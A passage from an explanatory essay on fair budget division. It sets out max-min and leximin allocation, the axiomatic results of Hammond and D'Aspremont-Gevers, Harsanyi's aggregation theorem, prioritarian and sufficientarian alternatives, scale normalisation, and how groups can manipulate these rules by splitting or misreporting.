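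Another way is to compare two divisions by what each person would lose if she didn't get the one she prefers. This supports the park supporters in the table, but it also leads to the strange result that the footpath gets the whole budget. If the council chose that division over the max-min one, 99 people would each lose 0.10, but the footpath's supporter would lose 0.90 under max-min, which is the largest loss. To avoid this, Scanlon's approach has to give extra weight to complaints from people at low levels, as he does. Infinite extra weight produces max-min, while less produces something more moderate, and the argument doesn't establish how much weight is right.

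### From two-person conflicts to leximin

A more formal approach starts with conditions, or axioms, that a ranking of divisions should meet, and works out which rankings meet them. Describe each division by the list of satisfactions it gives people. Four axioms matter most here:

- **Anonymity:** swapping two people's satisfactions doesn't change how good a division is.
- **The Pareto principle:** a division is better than another if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.
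- **Separability:** people who are equally satisfied under two divisions make no difference to how the two compare, whatever their level.
- **Hammond equity:** suppose two divisions differ only for two people, and one of them is worse off than the other under both. If the two disagree about which division is better, the one that the worse-off person prefers is at least as good.

Hammond introduced the last of these in his 1976 article *Equity, Arrow's Conditions and Rawls' Difference Principle*. In symbols, it covers cases where person *i*'s satisfaction rises from $y_i$ to $x_i$ and person *j*'s falls from $y_j$ to $x_j$, with

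$$y_i < x_i < x_j < y_j$$

and it makes *x* at least as good as *y*. Hammond proved that leximin is the only ranking that meets anonymity, the Pareto principle and Hammond equity. The proof also assumes that the comparison of two divisions depends only on people's satisfaction in those two, and that the ranking has to cover every possible list of satisfactions.

The proof is short for two groups. Let each group count as one person. Because of anonymity, we can write each list with the lower number first, as $(x_1, x_2)$ and $(y_1, y_2)$.

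1. If both numbers are the same in the two lists, the divisions are equally good, by anonymity.
2. If the lower numbers are equal and $x_2$ is greater than $y_2$, then *x* is better, by the Pareto principle.
3. If $x_1$ is greater than $y_1$ and $x_2$ is at least as great as $y_2$, then *x* is better, again by the Pareto principle.
4. If $x_1$ is greater than $y_1$ but $x_2$ is less than $y_2$, the groups are in conflict. Pick a number *z* between $y_1$ and $x_1$. By Hammond equity, $(z, x_2)$ is at least as good as $(y_1, y_2)$. By the Pareto principle, $(x_1, x_2)$ is better than $(z, x_2)$. So *x* is better than *y*.

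These cases cover everything, apart from those where *x* and *y* trade places. In each one, the result is the same as under leximin.

For example, compare (0.3, 0.4) with (0.2, 0.9). The list (0.25, 0.4) is at least as good as (0.2, 0.9) by Hammond equity. The list (0.3, 0.4) is better than (0.25, 0.4) by the Pareto principle, because one group gains and the other loses nothing. So (0.3, 0.4) is better than (0.2, 0.9).

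With more than two people, the same axiom works through a chain of two-person conflicts. Suppose three people have satisfactions of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and an alternative would give them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3.

1. Raise the first person to 0.15 and lower the second to 0.25. By Hammond equity, (0.15, 0.25, 0.9) is at least as good as the original.
2. Raise the first person to 0.18 and lower the third to 0.25. By Hammond equity again, (0.18, 0.25, 0.25) is at least as good as the list before it.
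3. Raise everybody to reach (0.2, 0.3, 0.3), which is better by the Pareto principle.

The first person gains 0.1, and the other two lose 0.6 each. With a longer chain, the same small gain could outweigh such losses to a million people. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) proves more generally that if a society settles every conflict between two people by some equitable standard, then under similar assumptions it has to apply the same standard to all its choices.

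One objection is that Hammond equity already assumes the conclusion, because it puts no limit on how much the better-off person can lose. It ranks (0.21, 0.22) at least as high as (0.2, 0.9), although one person gains only 0.01 and the other loses 0.68. Anyone who rejects max-min because of examples like the antibiotic will reject this axiom for the same reason.

### Why it matters what one can compare

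One reply to that objection is that leximin also follows from axioms that don't mention the worse-off person. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) drop Hammond equity and limit what a planner can know. She can tell whether one person is better off than another, but not whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. Her ranking must therefore stay the same if everyone's satisfaction scale is stretched or squeezed in the same way, as long as higher numbers stay higher.

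Suppose two people start at (0.2, 0.9), and compare two possible changes:

- Moving to (0.21, 0.22), which gives the worse-off person 0.01 and costs the other 0.68.
- Moving to (0.8, 0.89), which gives the worse-off person 0.6 and costs the other 0.01.

The planner can't distinguish between these two changes, even though they seem very different. In both, the worse-off person gains, the better-off person loses, and their order stays the same. Separability means that nobody else's level can make a difference either. So she has to make both changes or neither.

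The planner also can't treat all such changes as ties. If (0.21, 0.22) and (0.3, 0.31) were both exactly as good as (0.2, 0.9), they would be as good as each other, which the Pareto principle rules out because both people are better off in the second. The planner must therefore always favor the worse-off person or always favor the better-off one. Always favoring the better-off person leads to leximax, which gives absolute priority to the best-off. D'Aspremont and Gevers exclude leximax by adding a minimal equity axiom, which leaves only leximin.

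They also prove a matching result for utilitarianism. This time the planner can compare different people's gains and losses but not their levels of satisfaction, so adding a constant to one person's satisfaction under every division doesn't change the ranking. For example, (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.6) have the same total. Subtracting 0.2 from the first person's satisfaction in both lists and 0.6 from the second person's gives (0, 0.2) and (0.2, 0). These are equally good by anonymity, so the original lists are too. The same steps show that any two lists with equal totals are equally good, and the Pareto principle then makes a list with a higher total better.

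| What the planner can compare between people | Rule that follows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | One person's preferences always decide |
| Gains and losses, but not levels | Utilitarian sum |
| Levels, but not gains and losses | Leximin, after excluding leximax |
| Both | The axioms allow both rules, and possibly others |

The first row is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The other rows show that leximin and the utilitarian sum can both follow from reasonable-looking axioms, and that the choice between them depends on what information the planner may use. Of the two middle planners, one ignores how large a loss is and the other ignores whether the person who loses already has nothing, though both facts seem relevant.

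In the budget model, satisfaction is a share of the budget, so we can compare both levels and differences, and the last row applies. D'Aspremont and Gevers also thought that, once we compare people at all, it is most natural to allow both kinds of comparison. On that view, the theorem gives no reason to prefer leximin for a budget. It gives more support to leximin if the numbers show only who is better off. Whether they do depends on how we put different groups on a common scale. Harsanyi acknowledged that maximin could be a useful approximation in the study of taxes and income distribution because it relies less on detailed comparisons of people's utility.

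Later work has derived leximin in other ways. Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2017), in *Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities*, start with a ranking of distributions by inequality alone and show that it leads to leximin when combined with the condition that raising somebody's utility makes society better off. None of these theorems determines which axioms a council should accept. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, say that this kind of theory helps people find out which value judgments are compatible but can't settle every disagreement.

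### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi had another argument for the sum, which doesn't involve a veil of ignorance. His aggregation theorem of 1955 has two main assumptions. Each person and the planner rank lotteries by expected utility, and the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everybody else is. It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, plus a constant:

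$$W = c + \sum_i w_i u_i$$

The Pareto principle makes the weights positive. Making them equal takes a further assumption, such as anonymity on a common scale.

An example with two groups shows why this conflicts with max-min. Suppose satisfying group 1 completely and leaving group 2 with nothing is as good as the reverse. A planner who maximises expected utility must then be indifferent between either of these outcomes and a coin toss to decide between them. The coin toss gives each group an expected satisfaction of 0.5, and so does splitting the budget equally. Both groups are indifferent between the coin toss and the equal split, so the planner must be too. The equal split is therefore no better than giving everything to one group.

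A supporter of max-min has to reject one of these steps, and there are two ways to do it. The first is to apply the rule to people's chances before the draw, as the leximin lottery for classrooms in California did. The coin toss is then better than giving everything to group 1, even though its two possible results are equally good, which violates expected utility theory. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection to Harsanyi in 1967, arguing that a fair chance has value in itself. Harsanyi's defenders can answer that somebody ends up with nothing, with or without a coin toss.

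She can instead apply the rule to what people have after the draw. The coin toss always leaves one group with nothing, so it ranks below the equal split, even though neither group prefers one to the other. Hammond shows that caring about equality after the fact can also conflict with what people want. Two people with equal incomes disagree about a horse's chances, and both want to place a small bet on it. A planner who insists on equal incomes after the race must stop them, although both expect to gain.

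Rawls had a different objection to Harsanyi's use of expected utility. The utilities in the theorem come from people's choices between gambles, and Rawls thought attitudes to gambling have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that these choices reveal how much people care about things. If someone pays $5 for a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000, Harsanyi infers that she values the $1,000 at least 1,000 times as much as the $5. But she might just enjoy gambling, in which case the number doesn't measure how much good the money would do her. The debate continued long after 1975. *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, includes several chapters on Harsanyi's theorems, among them John Roemer's *Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Is Not a Utilitarian*.

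### Priority and sufficiency

Someone can care especially about badly off people without accepting max-min. Prioritarians, among whom the philosopher Derek Parfit is the best known, think that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it is. A common way to express this is to maximise

$$\sum_i f(u_i)$$

where *f* rises with satisfaction but gets flatter as satisfaction grows. If *f* is the square root, the original town gives about 78% of its budget to the park, 20% to the library and 2% to the clinic. If *f* is the logarithm, the result is the same as under the Nash product rule.

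A prioritarian accepts only limited losses in total satisfaction. With the square root, (0.5, 0.55) is better than (0.2, 0.9), although its total is 0.05 lower. But (0.21, 0.22) is worse than (0.2, 0.9), so the view violates Hammond equity, though it meets the other three axioms. Because it limits these losses, it fits most people's reactions to the antibiotic example better than max-min does. It is also close to what Scanlon says about individual complaints, except that it adds benefits together. Its main weakness is that, unlike max-min, it requires somebody to choose *f*, and the 2% for the clinic shows how much depends on that choice.

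Sufficientarians hold that what matters is whether people have enough. One version resembles what Rawls calls restricted utility, in which a society guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises average utility. If the town guarantees every group a satisfaction of 0.1, the highest total satisfaction is 52, reached by giving 80% to the park and 10% each to the library and the clinic. The Nash product rule gives the same minimum but a total of only 46. Guaranteeing 0.2 reduces the total to 44, and the highest possible guarantee, 1/3, gives the max-min division.

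Rawls regarded restricted utility as a much stronger rival than plain utilitarianism, but he had two main complaints about it. First, people would keep arguing about how high the minimum should be, with the better-off pressing to lower it. Second, the better-off could still gain at the expense of the worst-off above the minimum. The first complaint also applies to a town budget, although a town could avoid some of the argument by adopting the individual fair share of 1/*n* as its minimum. The second is less serious when the minimum is generous and the budget affects only a small part of people's lives.

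Another version of sufficientarianism aims to give enough to as many people as possible. Its division can differ sharply from max-min's when the budget can't provide enough for everyone. If each project needs at least half the budget to be useful, the town can fund a working park and library, which serve 90 residents but leave the clinic's 10 supporters with nothing. Max-min in the budget model gives each project a third of the budget, so none of them is useful.

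## How can the satisfaction of different groups be compared?

The budget model measures every group's satisfaction from 0 to 1, so getting half the budget counts as 0.5 whether a group's members desperately want a clinic or would mildly like a park. This is already a normalisation, a choice of zero point and unit that puts different groups' satisfaction on one scale. Once groups can like some projects more than others, the council has to choose the scale, and under max-min that choice can determine where most of the money goes.

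### Zero points and units

Economists usually treat utility as a numerical summary of someone's preferences. If her choices between lotteries are consistent in the sense that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined, a utility function can represent them. But its zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. If $u_i$ represents person *i*'s preferences, so does

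$$v_i = a_i u_i + b_i$$

for any positive number $a_i$ and any number $b_i$. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophy article about putting different people or different moral theories on a common scale, gives the example of Alice's preference between coffee and tea and Bob's between beer and vodka. Their utility functions alone can't show whose preference is stronger.

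The utilitarian rule needs a unit for each group but no zero points. The numbers $b_i$ add the same amount to the total under every division, so they can't affect which division has the highest total. Max-min needs both, because a change in either can change which group is least satisfied.

Suppose two groups are of equal size, one wants only a park and the other only a library, and each group's satisfaction is the share of the budget spent on its project. Max-min gives each project half the budget. If we add 0.4 to the library group's satisfaction under every division, the park's share rises to 70%, where both groups have a satisfaction of 0.7. The utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum of satisfactions, ranks all divisions equally before and after this change. Doubling the library group's original numbers instead hurts that group under max-min, which cuts the library's share to one third,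 but helps it under the utilitarian rule, which gives the library the whole budget.

Changing every group's scale in the same way does not affect which division the sum or max-min selects. With suitable units, the two rules can select the same division. The Nash product requires a zero point for each group's scale but not a common unit, because doubling one group's numbers doubles the product for every division and leaves the ranking of divisions unchanged.

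### Oscar the Grouch

Oscar the Grouch, the *Sesame Street* character who lives in a rubbish bin and dislikes nearly everything, is a useful test for max-min. Suppose Oscar wants only a scrapyard, and spending the town's whole budget on it would raise his satisfaction from 0 to just 0.01. Everyone else wants only a park, and the whole budget would raise their satisfaction from 0 to 1. If the scrapyard gets a share *s*, max-min makes the two levels equal:

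$$0.01\,s = 1 - s$$

This gives *s* = 0.99, so Oscar gets 99% of the budget, and everyone in the town, including him, has a satisfaction of just under 0.01. More generally, someone whose satisfaction can't rise above *m* gets a share of 1/(1 + *m*), which approaches the whole budget as *m* approaches zero.

A low starting point has a similar effect. Suppose money for the scrapyard raises Oscar's satisfaction as fast as money for the park raises everyone else's, but he starts at −5. He is then the least satisfied person under every division, so under max-min the whole budget goes to the scrapyard.

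The utilitarian rule, which maximizes total satisfaction, has the opposite weakness to max-min. It could give the whole budget to a group that gets enormous satisfaction from each dollar, while max-min would give that group very little. Robert Nozick called such a recipient a utility monster.

One fix is to count Oscar's best possible outcome as 1, like everybody else's. Max-min would then split the budget evenly between the scrapyard and the park. That seems right if Oscar's numbers are low because he is sparing with praise, or because he understates his satisfaction to get more money for his scrapyard. It seems wrong if they are low because he is in constant pain that only the scrapyard relieves a little, since rescaling would then hide that he is worse off than everyone else. Harsanyi's example of an expensive treatment that slightly helps one severely disabled person is like this second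 case, because that person really is badly off.

Rawls avoided much of this difficulty by comparing people's primary goods, such as income, rather than their satisfaction. The budget model similarly measures satisfaction by the money spent on approved projects. This measure doesn't depend on how pleased people say they are, so Oscar can't change it by claiming to be harder to please than others.

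### One budget on five scales

Suppose a town has a sports group and a theatre group and can fund three projects. The council estimates how much each group would pay, in thousands of dollars, for each project if that project received the whole budget. A project that receives part of the budget gives each group the same fraction of that value.

| Project | Value to sports group | Value to theatre group |
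|---|---|---|
| Sports hall | 100 | 0 |
| Theatre | 0 | 40 |
| Community centre | 60 | 30 |

Max-min leads to different divisions depending on how the council measures satisfaction:

| Measure of satisfaction | Hall | Centre | Theatre | Value to sports group | Value to theatre group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in dollars | 0% | 57% | 43% | 34 | 34 |
| Share spent on approved projects | 0% | 100% | 0% | 60 | 30 |
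| Fraction of best attainable value | 13% | 87% | 0% | 65 | 26 |
| Gain over a fallback | 0% | 100% | 0% | 60 | 30 |
| Fraction of best possible gain | 10% | 90% | 0% | 64 | 27 |

Comparing the dollar values directly is best for the theatre group, because its values are lower. But people's willingness to pay depends on their income as well as on how much they would benefit. If the theatre group is poor, max-min compensates by directing money towards it, while a utilitarian sum in dollars would favour the richer group. If the theatre group instead cares little about either project, its case is a milder version of Oscar's.

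The second measure uses approvals. If each group approves its favourite project and the centre, the centre gets the whole budget and both groups have a satisfaction of 1. Approvals are easy to collect, but the result depends on how much people must like a project before they approve it. If each group approved only its favourite, max-min would split the budget between the hall and the theatre. The sports group would get a value of 50 and the theatre group 20, which is worse for both than funding the centre.

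The third measure divides each group's value by the highest value it could get from the budget, which is 100 for the sports group and 40 for the theatre group. It assumes that each group would benefit equally from its own ideal budget, so it removes Oscar's advantage whether or not he deserves it. A group can also exploit the measure by understating the value of the compromise. If the theatre group said the centre was worth only 20 to it, max-min would give the theatre 9% of the budget and the centre 91%. The theatre group's true value would rise from 26 to 31.

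### Scaling from worst to best

When a project can make a group worse off, the council also has to decide which outcome counts as zero satisfaction. The zero-one rule, a common choice, sets each group's worst possible outcome at 0 and its best at 1. In the example, both groups' worst outcome has a value of 0, so the rule gives the same result as the third measure.

But the result of the zero-one rule can depend on projects that nobody would fund. Suppose someone proposes a waste incinerator next to the playing fields, worth −100 to the sports group and 0 to the theatre group. The sports group's scale now runs from −100 to 100, so the community centre moves up from 0.6 to 0.8. Max-min then takes the 13% away from the hall and gives 9% to the theatre. The incinerator gets nothing, yet the sports group's value drops from 65 to 55 because the new scale makes the group look easier to satisfy.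 A theatre supporter who understood the rule would therefore have good reason to propose the incinerator.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version of this rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. In any given decision, the best option would count the same for every theory, and so would the worst. *Statistical normalization methods* quotes two objections to the idea that such scaling is uniquely fair. Amartya Sen pointed out that one could just as well give the worst option a value of 0 and make the values of all the options add up to 1. Andrew Sepielli asked why we should equalise the maximum and the minimum rather than, say, the maximum and the mean. Sen's alternative would give 92% of the original budget to the centre and 8% to the hall, so using it would make little difference in this case.

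The article tentatively favours making the variance of each theory's scores equal. It formalises in two ways the idea that every theory should have an equal say, and equal variance is the only one of its methods that follows from reasonable assumptions under both. The article mainly covers rules that add up scores, which need only a common unit. Max-min also needs a zero point, so anyone using it with equal variance would have to choose one, such as each group's average score.

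The article also distinguishes between scaling within each decision and scaling across all the decisions someone might face. Scaling within each decision can lead a person who adds up the scores to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. For a council, scaling across decisions would mean setting each group's range from a long-term list of possible projects, so that one new proposal had little effect on the range. That would weaken the incinerator trick, but people would argue about which projects belonged on the list and how likely each one was.

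### Gains over a fallback

Bargaining theory takes its zero point from what would happen if the parties failed to agree. In 1977 the economist Ehud Kalai studied what is now known as the egalitarian solution, which makes everyone's gain over this fallback equal and as large as possible. If $d_i$ is group *i*'s fallback value, the corresponding max-min problem is

$$\max_p \min_i \left( u_i(p) - d_i \right)$$

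In the table, if talks fail, each group gets half the budget to spend on its favourite project, which gives the sports group a value of 50 and the theatre group 20. Funding the centre raises both values by 10. This solution uses the values from failed talks as the zero points, but the council still needs a common unit, since it has to believe that a gain of 10 for one group is as much as a gain of 10 for the other. If the theatre group's numbers were all a tenth as large, the division would be different.

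Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky had proposed a solution in 1975 that removes this requirement. It compares each group's gain with the largest gain it could have made:

$$\max_p \min_i \frac{u_i(p) - d_i}{m_i - d_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the most that group *i* could get while leaving every other group with at least its fallback. In the example, the calculation has three steps:

1. The sports group could reach 73.3 while the theatre group kept its 20, so its largest possible gain is 23.3.
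2. The theatre group could reach 31.7 while the sports group kept its 50, so its largest possible gain is 11.7.
3. Giving 90% to the centre and 10% to the hall produces gains of 14 and 7, which is 60% of the largest possible gain for each group.

Changing a group's zero point or unit doesn't change the fraction, so Oscar gets no advantage from small numbers. But comparing fractions assumes that equal fractions are equally good, even if one group could gain a great deal and the other almost nothing. The best possible gain also depends on the list of projects, and a group that could gain only a little has to get most of that gain before the fractions are equal.

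With more than two groups, making all the fractions equal can be wasteful. This would happen in the earlier example with projects *a*, *a2* and *b* if the fallback were to fund nothing. Haruo Imai solved this problem in 1983 by applying leximin to the fractions.

Both solutions depend heavily on the fallback. Suppose the council repeats last year's budget if the groups can't agree. That budget gave 80% to the hall and 20% to the theatre, so the fallback values are 80 and 8. Kalai's solution gives 60% to the hall and 40% to the centre, for values of 84 and 12. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 62% and 38%. The sports group does far better than when the fallback was half the budget each, because it can now refuse any division that lowers its value below 80.

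So before choosing either solution, the town needs to decide which fallback is fair:

- **Last year's budget** is easy to identify, but it preserves whatever advantages groups already had.
- **No spending at all** treats groups more alike, but it may not be a believable outcome if the council has to spend the money.
- **A separate slice for each group** gives everyone some power, but the size of each slice is itself a question of fairness.

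The third option can also leave nothing to bargain over. Without the community centre, splitting the budget equally between the hall and the theatre would be efficient, so neither group could gain without the other losing. Both solutions would then return the fallback, and the fairness of the result would depend entirely on how the slices were chosen.

A group can try to influence the fallback, for example by getting a favourable budget passed before negotiations begin. It can also exaggerate how satisfied it would be without an agreement. Its gains then look smaller than they are, and a rule that equalises gains gives it more.

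### Shares of the whole bundle

Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler found a way to compare the satisfaction of people who divide private goods without measuring how strongly they feel. They look for an efficient division in which each person likes her own share exactly as much as she would like some fraction of all the goods, with the same fraction for everyone. If two sisters share their mother's belongings, and each likes her share as much as she would like 80% of the whole estate, they count as equally satisfied.

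Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016) study this rule in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, for the simple case where a bundle's value is the sum of the values of its parts. They set the value of the whole bundle at 1 for each person and then apply leximin. Similarly, on websites like Spliddit, each user spreads 1,000 points over the objects, so someone who comes to like everything twice as much still has only 1,000 points to distribute.

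Leximin is needed because exact equality can again be wasteful. If one heir wants only the piano and two others share the car, giving the first heir only half of the piano would not help the other two.

The Pazner–Schmeidler rule guarantees each of *n* people at least 1/*n* of the value she puts on the whole bundle, and strictly more if an equal split of every object would be inefficient. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that the Nash product rule guarantees only the 1/*n* minimum in this setting. But adding another desirable object can make someone worse off under the Pazner–Schmeidler rule, which never happens under the Nash product rule.

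The rule is also easy to manipulate. A person gains from slightly understating the value of objects she receives and overstating the value of objects she doesn't. Suppose one sister gives 800 points to the piano and 200 to the paintings, and the other does the reverse. Each gets her favourite, worth 800 points. If the first sister instead claims that the piano is worth 600 and the paintings 400, she appears to be less satisfied than her sister, so the rule also gives her a sixth of the paintings. Her true value rises to 833 while her sister's falls to 667. She can work out which values to understate and which to overstate without knowing much about her sister's preferences.

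One way to compare groups' satisfaction is to ask what fraction of the budget, spent entirely as a group wished, would be as good for it as the actual division. With constant returns, this equals the fraction of the group's best attainable value that it receives. The two measures differ when extra money becomes less useful. Suppose the town can fund only the hall and the theatre, the hall's value rises in proportion to its funding, and the theatre's rises with the square root of its funding. Making both groups' fractions of their best value equal gives 62% of the budget to the hall and 38% to the theatre, because a small amount of funding is enough to produce much of the theatre's possible value. Making their equivalent fractions of the budget equal gives each project half.

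The equivalent fraction only requires a group to say which of two outcomes it prefers. But it counts groups with equal control over money as equally satisfied, even when the same money does one group far more good. It also requires a bundle that everybody wants. Bogomolnaia and colleagues note that when the bundle mixes good things with bad ones, there may be no efficient division that everyone finds equivalent to the same fraction of it. A list with both a park and an incinerator could cause the same problem.

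### Chickens and shrimp

Scales are even harder to choose when the parties are moral views. The research organisation Rethink Priorities built a Moral Parliament Tool in which delegates with different worldviews divide money among projects. Each project has a scale, the amount of good it would do if one fully valued all its effects. Each worldview has weights that determine how much of this good counts. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues describe the tool's maximin option as choosing the allocation "with the highest utility for the least-satisfied worldview".

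In one application, a charity decides how much to spend on farmed chickens, fish, shrimp and insects. The worldviews disagree about welfare ranges, which measure how much better or worse life can go for an animal compared with a human. Some worldviews use Rethink Priorities' average estimates. Others use estimates based only on features of the nervous system such as the number of neurons, which are much lower. Multiplying the number of animals that $1 million would affect by each welfare range gives a rough score:

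| Animal | Number affected | Average range | Neuron-based range | Score with average range | Score with neuron-based range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 50 million | 0.46 | 0.037 | 23 million | 1.85 million |
| Fish | 5 million | 0.34 | 0.00084 | 1.7 million | 0.004 million |
| Shrimp | 1.5 billion | 0.2 | 0.00088 | 300 million | 1.32 million |
| Insects | 1 billion | 0.2 | 0.00057 | 200 million | 0.57 million |

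When Rethink Priorities ran the full tool, maximin gave all the money to chickens. The scores above come from a simpler calculation, which assumes constant returns and leaves out attitudes to risk and the probability that each animal is sentient. But they show how such a result can arise.

On these scores, the neuron-based view has the lower total however the charity divides the money. Max-min therefore requires spending everything on chickens, which maximises that view's score, whatever happens to the other score. Switching the whole budget to shrimp would lower the neuron-based score by 29% and make the other score 13 times as high, but max-min doesn't allow it. As with Oscar, the neuron-based view's numbers are small whatever anyone does.

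The result changes if we put the two views on a common scale:

| Scale | Chickens | Shrimp |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 100% | 0% |
| Fraction of each view's best score | 24% | 76% |
| Average score of zero and equal variance | 27% | 73% |
| Gain over a fallback of half the budget each | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, both views reach 78% of their best score. Shrimp get more money because on the neuron-based view they are nearly three quarters as good a use of money as chickens, while on the other view chickens are less than a tenth as good as shrimp. In the last row, each view's supporters would spend their half of the budget on their favourite animal, and no other division is better on both views. The utilitarian sum gives everything to shrimp whether one adds the raw scores or the fractions.

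Raw max-min can also change the allocation abruptly when an estimate changes. If $1 million helped 2.2 billion shrimp instead of 1.5 billion, shrimp would have the higher score on both views, and the whole budget would switch from chickens to shrimp. With each view scaled to its best score, the chickens' share would fall gradually from 24% to zero as the estimate rose. This matters because the estimates are uncertain, and Rethink Priorities used roughly the mean where they varied widely.

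Clatterbuck and colleagues don't mention rescaling when they explain how the tool builds its scores. But the tool's website, also by Rethink Priorities, lists each worldview's raw valuations next to a "Normalized" column in which the best project has a value of 1.00. The published definition of maximin doesn't specify which column the rule uses. The chicken result suggests that it uses the raw valuations. With normalised ones, spending everything on chickens would leave the worldviews that prefer shrimp least satisfied, so moving some money to shrimp would raise the minimum.

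Equal project scales don't make worldviews comparable either. In Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements*, six worldviews divide money among health projects that would all do about the same amount of good if every benefit counted fully. One worldview, "Rule of Rescue", gives full weight to benefits for the worst-off 1% of people but a weight of only 0.1 to benefits for the better-off 90%. Air filtration in schools is a project whose benefits go evenly to everyone, so less than 14% of its benefit counts under these weights, while all of it counts under the utilitarian worldview's weights. Dividing all of a worldview's weights by ten wouldn't change its ranking of projects, but it could make that worldview the least satisfied under raw max-min and so give it priority.

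One reason to compare the raw animal scores is that both sets of welfare ranges use human welfare as their unit. But a low score doesn't mean that anyone is badly off. If the neuron-based estimates are right, less animal welfare is at stake and a mistake does less harm. Raw max-min gives the neuron-based view complete priority precisely because the least is at stake if that view is right, and none of the arguments for putting the worst-off person first supports doing so.

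## Should a larger group count for more?

A common scale lets the council compare one park supporter with one clinic supporter, but it doesn't settle whether the park should get more because it has six times as many supporters. Under max-min, the size of a group makes no difference. If 1,000 more people who wanted only a park moved into the town without the school, the park would still get a third of the budget.

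This property is called clone invariance, which means that adding voters with the same preferences as an existing voter does not change the result. In the linear program, each distinct list of approved projects adds one constraint, and another voter with the same list only repeats it. The later rounds of leximin don't change this, because clones always have the same satisfaction. However, this argument applies only when the budget is divisible. When projects must be funded in full, group sizes can break ties under leximin, as they did with the three projects costing 60.

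Moulin calls clone invariance a "fatal flaw" because it gives one person's preference as much weight as a thousand identical ones. He applies the same phrase to the utilitarian rule because it ignores minorities entirely.

In *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues are more lenient, and think it makes sense to treat a like-minded group as one person when, for example, a club has to give its members important training. Suppose the club has time for 20 sessions, and everyone needs ten to qualify. Thirty members can come only on Mondays and one only on Thursdays. Under max-min, the club holds ten sessions on each day, and everybody qualifies. A schedule in proportion to numbers would include at most one Thursday session, so the Thursday member wouldn't qualify, and the other 30 would get at least nine sessions they don't need. But for public budgets and broadcasting, Aziz and colleagues say that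 numbers "should definitely matter".

Clone invariance also fits the idea of comparing complaints one by one, since a complaint is no stronger when 60 people share it. It means that nobody gains by adding copies of a ballot that someone else has already cast. But if one resident asks for a skate ramp that nobody else wants, she gets a quarter of the town's budget.

### Who counts as a group?

A group is everyone who approves the same items, so the groups depend on how the council writes the ballot. Suppose it replaces the park with a playground, tennis courts and a pond, listed separately. If all 60 park supporters approve all three, they are still one group, and the three items together get a third of the budget. But if 20 approve only the playground, 20 only the tennis courts and 20 only the pond, the town has five groups that each get a fifth. The park items then get 60% in total, and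 the library and the clinic fall from 33% to 20% each, although they have as many supporters as before.

Milder disagreement has a smaller effect. Suppose each set of 20 approves a different pair of the three park items. Each supporter then approves of two thirds of the money spent on those items, and max-min gives the three items 43% of the budget together and the other two projects 29% each.

There is a simple formula for factions that have no projects in common. Let $v_k$ be the highest minimum satisfaction that faction *k* could give its own members if it had the whole budget. With a share $s_k$, its least satisfied member gets $s_k v_k$. Max-min makes these amounts equal across factions, so

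$$s_k = \frac{1/v_k}{\sum_j 1/v_j}$$

A faction gets more money the more its members disagree. For a united faction, $v_k$ is 1. For the park supporters, it is 2/3 when they approve different pairs and 1/3 when they approve different single items.

Aziz and colleagues propose a condition called decentralization, which requires that one faction's preferences among its own projects not affect what other factions get. Max-min violates this condition. In their example, one voter wants none of the projects that two others want. Max-min gives her half the budget if the other two agree on a project, but only a third if each of them wants a different one. The utilitarian rule also violates the condition.

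A bloc can also split on purpose. If the 60 park supporters like all three items but split their votes so that each approves only one, their satisfaction rises from 0.33 to 0.60. This works only if no single item appears on all of their lists. If they all keep approving the playground and differ only in what else they approve, funding the playground still satisfies all of them, and they gain nothing.

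Economists have studied the same problem in bankruptcy, where a firm owes more than it has left. Suppose a firm has $300 left and owes three creditors $600, $300 and $100. The equal awards rule pays everyone the same amount, up to what they are owed, so each creditor gets $100. If the largest creditor is a bank that moves half of its claim to a subsidiary, each of the four creditors gets $75, and the bank and its subsidiary collect $150 together. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) summarises research showing that equal awards deters creditors from merging their claims, while a rule that equalises their losses deters them from splitting. *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (de Frutos, 1999) proves that only the proportional rule deters both. That rule would pay the original three creditors $180, $90 and $30, and the bank would still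 get $180 in total if it split its claim.

This applies to a town budget only by analogy, because a single project can benefit several groups, as the school benefited both the library and clinic groups, while a dollar paid to one creditor can't also be paid to another.

Bargaining theory has a similar puzzle, in which someone can do worse bargaining as a member of a group than alone. Chae and Heidhues (2004) call this the joint-bargaining paradox in *A group bargaining solution*. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, repeats their explanation that people who merge give up several rights to talk in exchange for one. His remedy is to make a coalition's chance of having its proposal put to the others proportional to its size. In one example, two players can expect 1.135 each if they bargain separately and 1.125 each if they bargain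 as a coalition. The remedy raises the coalition figure to 1.167 each.

### What a group can claim in proportion to its size

If each voter controls 1/*n* of the budget, as the individual fair share assumes, people who want similar things should be able to pool their shares. Four conditions spell out what this gives a group *S* with |*S*| members:

- **Unanimous fair share:** if the members all approve exactly the same projects, each has a satisfaction of at least |*S*|/*n*.
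- **Group fair share:** at least |*S*|/*n* of the budget goes to projects that some member approves.
- **Average fair share:** if there is a project that all the members approve, their average satisfaction is at least |*S*|/*n*.
- **Core fair share:** the group could not take |*S*|/*n* of the budget and spend it so that some member is better off than under the actual division and no member is worse off.

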